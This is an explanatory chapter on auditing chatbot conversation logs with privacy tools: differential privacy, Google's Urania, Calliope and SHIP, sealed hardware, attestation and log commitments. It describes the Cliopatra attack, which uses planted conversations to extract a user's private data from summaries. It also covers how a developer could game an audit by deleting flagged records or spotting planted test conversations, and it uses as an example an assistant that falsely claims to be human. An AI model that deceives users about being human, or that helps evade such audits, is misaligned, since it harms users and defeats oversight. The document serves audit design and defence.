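Fixed labels don't remove the risk entirely. If an attacker plants 99 conversations with a rare label and the category then appears in the results, at least one other person must belong to it. The researchers haven't tried this on OpenAI's system. They ran Cliopatra against a tool that uses differential privacy, where the attack was much less reliable.

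The auditor could get a rate from three numbers but couldn't explain it. To find out why the denials occurred, the auditor would need a sample large enough for them to form their own cluster, or would have to go back to the reading room.

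## Differential privacy: a provable limit on what results reveal

An attacker who plants 99 conversations can get around a minimum of 100 users only because the count is exact. The developer could counter this by adding a small random number to every count before comparing it with the minimum. The category might then appear without a hundredth user or stay hidden despite one, so the attacker could no longer be certain whether that user exists.

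Differential privacy is a mathematical theory of how much randomness is needed to limit how far any one record can change the probability of any published result. The limit holds no matter what the attacker knows or which records they have planted in the data.

### The definition

Take a log D and a second log D′ that differs from it by one conversation, say the one in which Marta, the island vet, asked about her deposit. An analysis M reads a log and publishes a partly random result. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of logs and every set S of possible results:

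Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, including Marta's conversation in the log can't make any result much more or less likely. The privacy budget ε sets the limit. At ε = 1, her conversation can multiply the probability of a result by at most e, or about 2.7. At ε = 0.04, the factor is at most 1.04.

Suppose Marta's ex-husband thinks there is a 50% chance that her conversation is in the log. If δ is zero, a result published with ε = 1 can raise his estimate to at most 73%, and one with ε = 0.04 can raise it to at most 51%. These limits hold even if he has read every other conversation in the log.

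The second number, δ, allows for a chance that the guarantee fails. δ has to be very small. A system that published each conversation in full with probability one in a million would satisfy the definition with δ = 10⁻⁶, and from a million conversations it would publish one on average. For simple counts, δ can be zero.

Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from learning general facts. If an audit shows that a property website's assistant always claims to be human, the ex-husband can guess that it lied to Marta. But he could have guessed this even if she had kept her conversation out of the log.

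### Adding noise to the audit's counts

The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to publish a private count. It adds random noise to the count, drawn from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The width of the distribution, b, is the largest change one record can make to the count, divided by ε. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t/b).

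In the running audit, each account contributes one conversation, so it can change the count of 40 flags by at most one. At ε = 1, b is also 1, and the published count would be between 37 and 43 about 95% of the time. In the attack with 99 planted conversations, the category would appear with this noise 50% of the time if one more user belonged to it and 18% of the time if no one else did.

This privacy protection barely reduces the audit's precision. Sampling error already makes the count of 40 uncertain by about 12 in either direction, so the 95% interval for the corrected denial rate stays at roughly 0.4% to 1.8%.

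Two rules let the auditor calculate how much privacy budget a whole audit uses. Under composition, the budgets of successive analyses of the same data add up. An auditor who asked for the same count 100 times, with fresh noise each time, could average the answers and recover the 40 exactly, but would use a total budget of ε = 100. Under post-processing, calculations based only on a published result use no more of the budget, so the auditor can correct the noisy count for the grader's mistakes or turn it into a chart.

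Publishing counts of groups that don't overlap requires a smaller total ε. Each conversation in the audit gets one of three labels, so adding or removing it changes only one of the three counts. The developer can publish all three with a total ε of 1.

The same is true of a breakdown by language, but there the noise makes the counts unreliable. Forty flags across 50 languages average less than one per language, which is smaller than the typical noise. In two or three languages, the noise alone would exceed 3. Some counts would also come out negative, and replacing those with zeros would inflate the total. Even if the grader had flagged nothing in any language, the 50 published counts would then add up to about 25.

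### Protecting one conversation or one person

Because the audit takes one conversation per account, hiding a conversation also hides the account. If each account could contribute ten conversations, one person could change the count by ten, so protecting that person equally well would take ten times the noise. The noise would exceed 30 as often as it now exceeds 3. With a count of 40, the 95% interval for the corrected rate would run from zero to about 2.8%.

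The developer has to set the noise for the heaviest users, even if most people have only one or two conversations. If every account contributed ten, the flag count would probably also grow about tenfold, so the noise would be no larger relative to the count than before.

An auditor can avoid the problem by counting people rather than conversations. The grader would check all of an account's conversations and report only whether the assistant had denied being an AI in any of them. One account could then change the count by at most one, however many conversations it contained. Someone the assistant lied to every night for a month would still be counted, but only once. As with long conversations, the grader would have more chances to raise a false alarm when an account had many conversations.

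A guarantee for single conversations protects a user's whole history much more weakly. If Marta discusses her illness in 50 conversations and each has a guarantee of ε = 1, her whole history is protected only at ε = 50. The people who donated their ChatGPT histories to Karnam and colleagues averaged 461 conversations each.

Google has used a differential privacy guarantee that covers all of a user's data together in a real product. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how the company analyses transcripts from Recorder, a voice-recording app on its Pixel phones, for people who turned on a setting that shares data for improvements. A language model on sealed hardware sorts each transcript into a topic, and only noisy totals leave the hardware, with ε = 1 per user.

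Google's analysts can change the model's question as often as they like, because the noise protects users whatever the question is. Even if someone wrote a question to single out one user, the noisy totals wouldn't reveal the answer. An auditor could replace Google's question with a grading instruction. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest having a model rate the accuracy of the app's own summaries this way, which would come close to an audit of conduct.

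### How Urania summarises conversations

A noisy count works well when the auditor knows what to count. To explore a log without a list of questions, the auditor needs a tool more like Clio. In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built such a tool at Google Research that applies differential privacy at every step that uses the conversations to produce a result.

Urania creates embeddings as Clio does, but groups them with a private version of k-means. This version adds enough noise that no single conversation can move the groups' centres much, and it outputs only the centres. Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments, because they would reveal which conversations were in the log.

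Next, Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those whose noisy size is too small. Because of the noise, an empty cluster sometimes passes this check. Urania gives such a cluster random keywords so that it looks like the others.

For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of the conversations and assigns each one up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the choices, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. One conversation can change five of these counts, so each count needs five times as much noise as it would if a conversation could change only one.

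Finally, a model writes a title and a short description from the keywords alone, so an instruction planted in a conversation can't make it include Marta's diagnosis. At most, an attacker can influence which keywords from the list become frequent enough to keep.

The keyword list can come from public conversations, which costs nothing, or from the private ones, which uses some of the budget. In one of the published settings, the total comes to 14:

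| Step | Budget (ε) |
|---|---|
| Drawing up the keyword list from private conversations | 1 |
| Placing the cluster centres | 8 |
| Estimating the cluster sizes | 1 |
| Counting keywords in the clusters | 4 |
| Writing the descriptions | 0 |
| Total | 14 |

A budget of 14 allows one conversation to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^14, or about 1.2 million. In the worst case, someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that Marta's conversation was in the log could end up thinking it more likely than not. This mathematical guarantee is very weak, although a real attacker would probably learn far less.

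Google's explanation of the tool could mislead readers about what it protects. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, describe ε as a limit on any single user's influence. But the guarantee that Liu and colleagues prove covers only a single conversation, and they list protection for whole users as an open problem.

### What Urania loses

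Liu and colleagues ran Urania on the public LMSYS-Chat-1M collection and compared the results with those of a simplified copy of Clio. Topic coverage is the share of the copy's topics that also appeared in Urania's descriptions. The total budgets below include the cluster sizes and the keyword list:

| Name of the setting | Total ε | Largest factor (e^ε) | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | 0.907 |
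| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 1.2 million | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 3,000 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | 148 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest private setting to 300 at the strongest. Much of the loss comes from the private clustering, which places some centres so badly that no conversations end up near them. Between the two weakest settings, Urania lost 11% of its clusters but 36% of its topic coverage, so it may have been losing certain kinds of conversation, though the researchers couldn't tell which kinds.

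When a language model compared the two tools' descriptions of the same conversation, it preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. Knop and Liu suggest that common keywords make descriptions more concise and focused. But when a model scored the descriptions separately, both tools averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. The denials an auditor is looking for could disappear in the same way if no keyword on the list related to claiming to be human.

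### Attacking Urania

Liu and colleagues tested Urania for leaks with 100 invented conversations. In half of the runs, one of the conversations was sensitive, and they checked whether the published descriptions resembled it. Their detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Urania's score is only weak evidence that it prevents leaks, because the detector hardly worked even on the simplified Clio, which was unprotected.

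Annamalai and colleagues used a much stronger test. They turned Cliopatra, their attack with planted conversations, on Urania, with 1,000 conversations in the log and an attacker who knew five of the patient's symptoms. Guessing from the symptoms, age and sex was right 50% of the time. The table shows how often the attack named the right disease:

| Models running the tool | Copy of Clio | Urania, ε = 50 | Urania, ε = 25 |
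|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 93% | 83% | 48% |
| Gemma | 71% | 56% | 44% |
| Llama | 60% | 53% | 46% |
| Claude | 63% | 53% | 47% |

At ε = 25, the attacker would have done slightly better by ignoring Urania's output. The noise can make a description name a disease the patient doesn't have, and an attacker who believes it replaces a reasonable guess with a wrong one.

The attack failed even at ε = 25, where the permitted factor is about 72 billion. That can happen because the definition covers every possible attacker, including one who knows every other conversation, while Cliopatra's attacker knows only a few facts about one patient. Annamalai and colleagues chose such large budgets for comparison with Clio's privacy check and say these budgets would probably be inadequate in practice. Cliopatra was also designed for Clio, so an attack designed for Urania's keyword step might do better, and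 only a small ε rules that out.

### A much smaller budget on real conversations

Google has since used Urania on its own users' conversations with a far smaller privacy budget. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images. They sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters and had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the user had asked for a person to be removed. The total privacy budget for all the published statistics was at most ε = 0.04, with δ = 0.

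Random sampling helps to make such a small number possible. If a conversation has only a small chance of being in the sample, and nobody knows whether it was, an attacker can learn even less about it. For an analysis with budget ε on a sample that includes each record independently with probability q, the budget for the whole log is:

ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

If the running audit's million accounts were a random 1% of the developer's accounts, the audit's ε of 1 would shrink to about 0.017.

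The 0.04 again applies to a single conversation. Someone with 50 image conversations in the sampled period would have a weaker guarantee, ε = 2, for all of them together.

Differential privacy does nothing to correct the model's errors, and an auditor can't have people check for them when nobody may read the conversations. The researchers in this study therefore treat their results as rough rankings. For example, Pakistan ranked first for requests in the style of internet memes, at 0.7% of conversations, but false alarms alone could explain a rate that low.

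### Better summaries for the same budget

Two Google-led projects from October 2026 try to learn more within a small privacy budget. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) uses keywords instead of clustering conversations by embeddings. A model picks keywords for each conversation, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts and drops rare keywords. A model then proposes topics based on the remaining keywords, sorts the conversations into them, and repeats the process to find subtopics.

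With a small privacy budget, Calliope keeps fewer keywords and its topics become broader, while Urania's clusters become partly random. In tests with budgets from 0.1 to 10, Calliope's descriptions matched the conversations better than Urania's. Running Calliope on a dataset of over a million short texts costs about $175, compared with $40 for Urania.

An auditor would need to be careful with Calliope's topic names, because the model proposes topics from its general knowledge if no keywords survive. It might well suggest "assistant claims to be human" because that is a plausible thing for an assistant to do. The auditor would have to rely on the noisy count next to the topic to tell whether it had happened.

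In *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), analysts first write down their questions. A model identifies the attributes those questions concern, and other models build categories for each attribute and sort every conversation into them. SHIP then publishes an artificial table that roughly preserves how the categories occur together. No row describes a real conversation. For the running example, the columns might be the language, the kind of product, whether the user asked the question, and how the assistant answered. Because of post-processing, the auditor could query the table any number of times without using more of the privacy budget.

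On WildChat with ε = 1, an AI agent that could see only the published results answered 63% of factual questions correctly using SHIP, 45% using the best competing method and 6% using Urania. The comparison favours SHIP, because Urania was designed for exploring themes and the reference answers used three levels of categories, as SHIP does. SHIP's accuracy was lower with larger privacy budgets, at 53% for ε = 5 and 59% for ε = 10, even though larger budgets require less noise. Something other than privacy noise must therefore account for many of the errors.

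SHIP also did badly on sequences. When Chen and colleagues asked for the order in which conversations moved between topics, the table contained too many short sequences and missed the long ones. An auditor who wants to know whether the assistant gives way after a user asks "are you human?" for the third time should record that in a separate column.

### Private synthetic conversations

Because auditors would often prefer text they can read, researchers have tried to produce artificial conversations that resemble the real ones as a group, using differential privacy to limit what they reveal about any single real conversation. *DP-RFT* (2026), for example, trains a language model to write such texts and includes examples based on WildChat with ε = 1.

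*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for texts that stay on users' own devices. The method finds groups of similar texts and calculates a noisy average of each group's embeddings. A model then turns each average into text. Each user has only one text, so the privacy guarantee covers the user. The method would need to be extended for people with long chat histories.

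They also added a rule that the output should almost never resemble a rare text. Differential privacy alone doesn't ensure this, because a random output can happen to resemble somebody's unusual message. The rule makes sense for protecting Marta, but it is a serious problem for an audit. Denials make up about 4 in 100,000 of the audit's conversations, so a method with this rule would, by design, almost never produce anything like them unless they closely resembled many ordinary conversations.

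Synthetic conversations can mislead auditors even without added noise. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) compared synthetic mental-health chats with transcripts of real counselling. The synthetic chats overemphasised clinical details, such as the severity of someone's depression, included too little about the rest of the person's life, and were less emotionally volatile. If synthetic users are calmer than real ones, an auditor may never see how the assistant responds to a panicking user.

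A synthetic conversation can't prove that an assistant did something, because the model that wrote the conversation may have invented the behaviour. Private synthetic conversations could still be useful for practice. For the outside groups that worked with Anthropic, synthetic conversations modelled on Claude's own traffic might have been better practice than WildChat.

### Hiding rare records and finding rare misconduct

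Differential privacy requires that a result be almost equally likely with or without any one conversation. If an assistant helped one user plan a murder, the published results must therefore look nearly the same as if it hadn't. This limit follows from the definition, so no differentially private algorithm can avoid it.

For conduct that happens more than once, the auditor can calculate how many cases are needed to detect it reliably. Suppose ε = 1, each account contributes one conversation, and the auditor treats any noisy count above 3 as a sign of real misconduct. The noise would cause a false alarm about 2.5% of the time if there were no cases, and the auditor would detect the misconduct about 97.5% of the time if there were six. At a rate as low as six cases in a million conversations, the grader's mistakes would be a far bigger problem than the noise.

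The number of cases needed rises quickly as the auditor looks for more kinds of misconduct. If 20 kinds share the privacy budget, and one conversation could show all of them, each count needs 20 times the noise. The auditor would then need about 120 cases of each kind.

Misconduct that nobody thought to label in advance is even harder to find. If the auditor chooses a label beforehand, the software can publish a noisy count for it even when the true count is zero, so the label's presence in the results reveals nothing. But if the software takes labels from the conversations themselves, publishing a label reveals that somebody's conversation contained it, so the software has to suppress rare labels.

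Liu and colleagues give a formula for the minimum noisy count a label must exceed to appear in the results. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that minimum is 14 if each conversation can contribute one label, and 66 if it can contribute five. A label shared by all 40 flagged conversations would almost certainly appear in the first case but would have only about a 1 in 400 chance in the second.

Auditors should therefore use differential privacy mainly for rates they have defined in advance. For single serious incidents, they need people or software with access to individual records, as in a reading room or Anthropic's safety runs.

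### Who sets the budget and what uses it up

There is no generally accepted value of ε for conversation logs. The Google systems described here use values from 0.04 to 17, which aren't directly comparable because some protect individual conversations and others protect individual users. A developer can choose a very small ε to look careful, but this also hides its assistant's misconduct. An auditor is tempted to choose a larger ε because it gives more precise results and the users bear the risk.

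It would be better for a regulator or an independent ethics committee to set the total ε, after seeing how much noise it would add to the audit's main counts. The auditor could then decide how to divide it. In the running audit, ε = 1 would be an easy choice because it already makes the promise meaningful, and a larger value would barely improve the estimate. At ε = 0.1, the noise would change a count by more than 30 about 5% of the time, which is too much when the count is 40.

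How quickly repeated audits use up the privacy budget depends on whether the guarantee protects a conversation or a user. Suppose the auditor analyzes each week's new conversations with ε = 1. Each conversation appears in only one audit, so its guarantee stays at ε = 1. Someone who uses the assistant all year could appear in 52 audits, which would weaken that person's guarantee to ε = 52. To keep every user's guarantee at ε = 1 for the whole year, the developer would have to add enough noise that it would exceed 156 about 5% of the time.

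Sampling largely solves this. If each audit used a fresh random 1% of accounts and nobody learned which ones, the total privacy loss from 52 audits would be about 0.9. But the developer's own published statistics draw on the same privacy budget. A company could use up a year's budget on reports about how people use its product, then tell the auditor that none was left. Whoever sets the budget should reserve part of it for audits.

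A dishonest developer can also use the noise to hide underreporting. If the true count is 40 flags, it could report 37 at ε = 1, or 10 at ε = 0.1, and blame the difference on chance. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the software drew the noise at random and that nobody at the company chose it.

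## Checking that the analysis was honest and the log complete

Suppose the developer in the running audit reports 10 flagged conversations when the agreed grader would have flagged 40. It might have run a different program, such as one with a more lenient grading instruction or with noise chosen by hand. Or it might have run the agreed program after deleting 30 of those 40 conversations from the log. Engineers have good defences against a swapped program, and Google already uses them in a product. Missing records are much harder to detect, and they can also result from an honest mistake, such as a careless database query that loses half the data.

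### Proving which program ran

The operator of an ordinary server can see everything on it and change any program it runs. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor whose contents the operator can't read or alter. AMD and Intel build these into some of their server chips.

Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which program is running in the sealed area. When the program starts, the chip calculates the program's fingerprint, a short string of characters that would be completely different if anyone changed one letter of the code. The chip then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. To make the comparison, the auditor must be able to read the source code and compile it into the same program, bit for bit.

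In the running audit, the sealed program would contain the grader, count its labels and draw the noise. Nobody at the company could then choose the noise, but someone could still run the program repeatedly and report the most favorable result. With a privacy budget of ε = 0.1 and a true count of 40, 20 runs would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one count of 20 or below. The system therefore also has to record each run in a form the developer can't erase.

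### How Google's system works

Google uses a system with all of these features to analyze recordings from its Recorder app. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

Before a phone uploads a transcript, it fetches an encryption key from a key service that itself runs in a trusted execution environment. The phone checks that the key service's code appears in a public transparency log, a list that anyone can read and nobody can secretly alter. It then encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy, which names the programs that may open the transcript and the privacy settings they must use. The policy must also be in the log, so Google can't show researchers a strict policy while giving some phones a looser one.

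Google stores the encrypted transcripts but can't read them. The key service checks a program's attestation and releases a transcript's decryption key only if the transcript's policy allows it. Inside the sealed area, the language model that sorts transcripts by topic handles one upload at a time and resets completely between uploads, so nothing can carry over. Another sealed program adds up the topics and applies differential privacy before any result leaves.

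The key service also records which uploads have already contributed to a result, and it won't release a result that would take any upload over its limit. If Google restarted the service to wipe that record, the restart would also destroy the decryption keys.

Google's access policy specifies the noise but not the model or the question it answers, which Google supplies while the system is running. An outsider can therefore verify that Google learned only noisy totals, but can't tell from the policy what Google asked the model. In an audit, the policy would also need to include fingerprints of the grading instruction and the grader.

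The per-user privacy guarantee also depends on how the phones' uploads are scheduled, which is outside the policy. Lagzdin and Ramage describe the ε of 1 as applying to each user, but the system enforces it for each upload. For the guarantee to hold for each user, the people who set up an analysis have to schedule uploads carefully. Google plans to let the server regroup uploads by user instead.

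### Side channels, chip makers and scale

An operator who can't read the sealed memory can still see how long the program runs, how long the encrypted inputs are and which parts of memory the program uses. These side channels can leak information about the data, and Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't yet protect against them. Gascón and Raykova (2026) write in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers regularly discover new side channels, some of which defeat the hardware's guarantees altogether, and they expect more to be found.

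One solution is an extra layer of encryption that lets a server add up numbers from many phones without decrypting any single one. If the hardware failed, an attacker would still see only the total. But the phones have to calculate the numbers themselves, so this method can't protect text when a model reads it on a server, as the running audit's grader does.

In a chatbot audit, a forged attestation would be worse than a leak to the developer operating the machine. The developer already has the conversations, so it would gain little from a leak. It would gain much more by passing off a lenient grader as the agreed one, and it has physical access to the machine, which is in its own building.

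The auditor also has to trust the chip maker, because anyone with the maker's signing keys could attest to a program that never ran. Cheu and colleagues assume that the maker is independent of the company running the analysis, which is reasonable while Google uses AMD chips. But in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a talk from June 2026, Tandon lists Google's own AI chips among the hardware the system may use next. Google would then be both maker and operator, so an outside auditor should probably insist on chips from another company.

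At the time of the talk, Google's production analyses ran only on ordinary processors, using the small model Gemma 3 4B and batches of up to about 100,000 inputs. The running audit's million conversations would take ten batches of that size, which seems manageable. The model's accuracy is a bigger concern, because lowering its specificity by one percentage point would reduce the audit's corrected denial rate to zero. Tandon says speed and memory make it hard to move to models with more than 20 billion parameters, about five times the current size.

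### When the developer already holds the conversations

Recorder's transcripts start on a phone, and Google never sees them unencrypted. But a chatbot developer normally has to read a message on its own servers to answer it, and then keeps a copy, so sealed hardware added later can't hide Marta's conversation about her deposit from the developer.

The hardware would still let the auditor's program read the conversations without showing them to the auditor, who would get signed proof of which program ran. But a chatbot audit would lack a safeguard in Google's system, where each phone encrypts its own data and decides which programs may open it. The developer would instead load the log into the sealed area, and the auditor could not tell from the signed proof whether the developer had left anything out.

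A developer could avoid this by running the assistant itself in sealed hardware and having the same program write the log. Cheu and colleagues note that Apple and Meta have built systems that run language models on sensitive data in this way. This would be a major change for a large chatbot, and would make it harder for staff to investigate abuse or diagnose failures.

The outside groups that studied Claude's traffic in 2026 had to rely mostly on Anthropic's word. Anthropic arranged an outside privacy audit, but in its announcement it mentioned no outside check of which program ran or whether the sample was complete.

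### Sending the auditor's code to the data

OpenMined, a nonprofit, has spent years working on practical ways to let outsiders analyse data they can't see. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the basic procedure. The company puts its data on a server and gives the researchers mock data with the same structure. The researchers write their code using the mock data and submit it with an explanation. If the company approves, the code runs on the real data and the researchers receive only the results.

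In 2023, OpenMined tried this at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. The trial came out of the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online formed after a terrorist attack in New Zealand. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, reports that four outside researchers queried the two companies' records of user interactions. LinkedIn's data had about 70 million rows, each showing the top post in someone's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, the project that supplied the privacy software.

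OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that researchers found Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos, but the top 10% of videos received 75% of the recommendations. Beers and Toner think the same set-up could show whether a chatbot gives toxic replies to real users.

However, the companies kept a lot of control. They could refuse any question, and LinkedIn set the researchers' privacy budget. OpenMined says that in the software's strictest setting, employees see every line of outside code before it runs on private data. This is sensible security, but a dishonest company could use the code to work out exactly which records to remove before running it. The simple set-up at Dailymotion also gave the researchers no hardware proof that the company had run their code unchanged.

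OpenMined used sealed hardware in a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The hardware produced certificates showing that it had run only code approved by both sides. The evaluation took less than two hours, but it was a rehearsal using GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions.

A trial with real secrets followed in August 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how two outside groups tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Google couldn't see the prompts, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The aim was to keep models from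 being optimised for the test, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

This trial used graphics processors, so sealed hardware can already run a commercial model that might grade better than Gemma 3 4B. However, the trial used only test prompts and no users' conversations.

Keeping the grading instruction secret could also help an audit of logs, because a developer that doesn't know the instruction can't easily remove the conversations it would flag. The developer would reasonably hesitate to run an instruction it hasn't read on its users' chats, but a system like Google's would release only noisy totals, whatever the instruction was. The auditor could give the developer a cryptographic hash of the instruction at the start and publish the wording afterwards, so that others could check it hadn't changed. Beers and Toner report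 that OpenMined is developing features to keep researchers' code private.

### What zero-knowledge proofs can add

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. In the running audit, the statement might be that the agreed grader flagged 40 conversations in the log with a certain fingerprint. The developer would produce the proof from the log, and the auditor could check it without seeing any conversations. The proof relies on mathematics instead of hardware, so the auditor wouldn't have to trust the chip maker.

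The main problem is that proving a computation was correct takes far longer than doing it. Even if the developer could prove the grader's work on one conversation in a minute, a million conversations would take one machine almost two years. Simple steps are much faster to prove, so a practical audit might use zero-knowledge proofs for drawing the sample, counting the labels and adding the noise, and run the grader on sealed hardware.

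The auditor could also ask for proofs of only some of the grader's labels. The developer would first commit to all million labels, and the auditor would then pick 1,000 at random to check. If the developer had falsified 1% of the labels, the auditor would almost certainly notice. But the developer could reduce 40 flags to 10 by changing just 30 labels, and the sample would have a 3% chance of including any of those.

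Even a complete set of proofs would apply only to the log the developer supplied. If the developer had deleted the 30 conversations beforehand, it could still give a valid proof that the grader flagged 10.

### Fixing the log before anyone asks about it

A developer can't secretly delete records that it has already committed to. A cryptographic commitment is a published fingerprint of data that stays private. Every night, the developer would attach a long random number to each new conversation record and calculate a fingerprint of the two together. It would then take a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints and repeat this until only one was left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. The developer would publish the last fingerprint, which depends on every record in the log.

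The random numbers protect users. Without them, Marta's ex-husband could guess the exact wording of a short record, calculate its fingerprint and look for a match among any fingerprints the developer had disclosed.

To prove that a conversation is in a log of a million, the developer has to reveal only that record, its random number and about 20 other fingerprints, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. The auditor can combine these and check that the result matches the published fingerprint. Google's phones use a similar proof to check that a program is in the public transparency log.

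The sealed program could do the same for the whole log. Before grading anything, it would recalculate the final fingerprint from the records it received and stop if the result didn't match the published one. The developer should publish its commitments before the auditor chooses the week to study and supplies the random numbers for drawing the sample.

Developers still have to delete some conversations when users ask or the retention period ends. They can delete the text and the random number but keep the record's fingerprint, which is then practically useless to anyone trying to guess the text. The tree still works, and the auditor can count the deleted records and ask the developer to explain them.

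A commitment covers only the records the developer puts into it. If the logging software skips temporary chats, or someone removes a conversation before the nightly fingerprint, the commitment will still match the incomplete log. Beers and Toner identify deleting a model's logs as one way to game an audit, and list protection against it as a possible feature of future systems.

### Planting conversations in the log

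An auditor can test for missing records by talking to the assistant through ordinary accounts, keeping copies, and later asking the developer to prove that each conversation is in the committed log. Suppose the developer has removed 1% of all records at random. Each planted conversation has a 99% chance of surviving, so the chance that all 300 survive is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The auditor would therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Smaller removals require many more planted conversations:

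| Records removed at random from a log of a million | Planted conversations needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (5%) | about 60 |
| 10,000 (1%) | about 300 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | about 3,000 |
| 40 (0.004%) | about 75,000 |

Removing conversations at random would barely change the denial rate, however, because it would remove denials and honest replies in the same proportion. A developer that wanted a better result would delete the denials. If the auditor's 300 conversations were all about recipes and spreadsheets, none of them would be deleted, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the log was probably complete.

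The planted conversations therefore have to resemble the ones that the developer would want to remove. In the running audit, those are conversations in which the assistant denied being an AI. At a denial rate of 1.12%, the auditor would have to ask the question roughly 450 times to expect five denials. If the developer had deleted half of all denials, the chance that all five survived would be about 3%, so five planted denials would be more useful than thousands of planted conversations about recipes.

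Williams and colleagues found that a model can recognise nearly all conventional tests, so planted conversations are difficult to make convincing. A dishonest developer could use such a model to find the likely plants, keep those in the log and delete the other denials. New accounts that all ask the same question would look suspicious even without a model.

Conversations from real users would be much harder to recognise. Karnam and colleagues' 300 donors supplied about 138,000 conversations. An auditor could recruit similar donors after the developer had published its commitments, and check whether their conversations were in the log. The developer couldn't have known in advance whose conversations would be checked. The check would still miss kinds of conversation that donors rarely have or have already deleted.

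The auditor has to check the committed log directly, because differential privacy hides the effect of any single conversation, including one the auditor planted, on the published totals. Some conversations will be missing from the log for innocent reasons. For example, Anthropic removes networks of automated accounts and might well mistake an auditor's accounts for one. The auditor and the developer should agree beforehand on which reasons are acceptable.

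The auditor can't detect fake records that the developer has added by planting conversations. Suppose the developer invented another 2,000 conversations in which someone sincerely asked the question and the assistant answered honestly. The grader would wrongly flag about 20 of them, bringing the total to 60 flags in 4,000 conversations, and the corrected rate would fall from 1.12% to about 0.56%. Google's system doesn't prevent fake inputs either, as Cheu and colleagues point out. The auditor could compare the number of conversations with records that are harder to falsify, such as customers' bills, though this would help little with free accounts.

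### Facebook's missing users

Academics have already worked for months with an incomplete log from a large company. King and Persily, writing for the research consortium Social Science One, announced a Facebook dataset covering 38 million web addresses that people had shared publicly more than 100 times. The dataset contained more than 10 trillion numbers about who had viewed, shared and reacted to these addresses. According to Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ*, the company had added noise to give differential privacy for single actions, such as one click.

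Researchers had to use the data on Facebook's servers. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021) noticed in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* that the dataset had grown since its public description. They had no copy of an earlier version, so they wrote that they "cannot verify exactly what changes have been made over time". A published fingerprint of each version would at least have shown them when the data changed.

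They estimated with 95% confidence that Fox News links had between 22.2 and 22.3 billion views. This narrow interval accounted only for the privacy noise, even though the dataset was missing about half of Facebook's US users.

In August 2021, Facebook's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* announced a public report on the most widely viewed posts and pages. That year, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino compared the report with the dataset Facebook had given researchers and found that they didn't match, according to Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data*. Facebook had left US users with no detectable political leaning out of the dataset. It called this a technical error and apologised.

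Attestation wouldn't have caught this mistake, because a program can run exactly as agreed on the wrong data. A commitment to the faulty dataset wouldn't have either. Test accounts might have, if the researchers could have checked for them in the underlying records, but only if some of those accounts followed no political pages. Those accounts would have been missing from the data, while accounts that followed lots of political pages would all have been included.

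The comparison that worked had a weakness, because both sets of figures came from Facebook. If the company had made the same mistake in the public report, the figures would probably have matched. Another researcher, Alice Marwick, told Engadget that outsiders couldn't verify the public report because they had no access to the data behind it.

The error seriously damaged research. Forty-seven people joined a call where Facebook apologised, and one of them, Megan Squire, said that all their projects were at risk and some were "completely destroyed". Smith (2021) reports in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* that researchers said they had lost months of work and that some doctoral degrees were in danger. Bailey and colleagues had published their paper only two weeks before the news. They added a note that it covered only half of US users, whose behaviour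 might differ from everyone else's.

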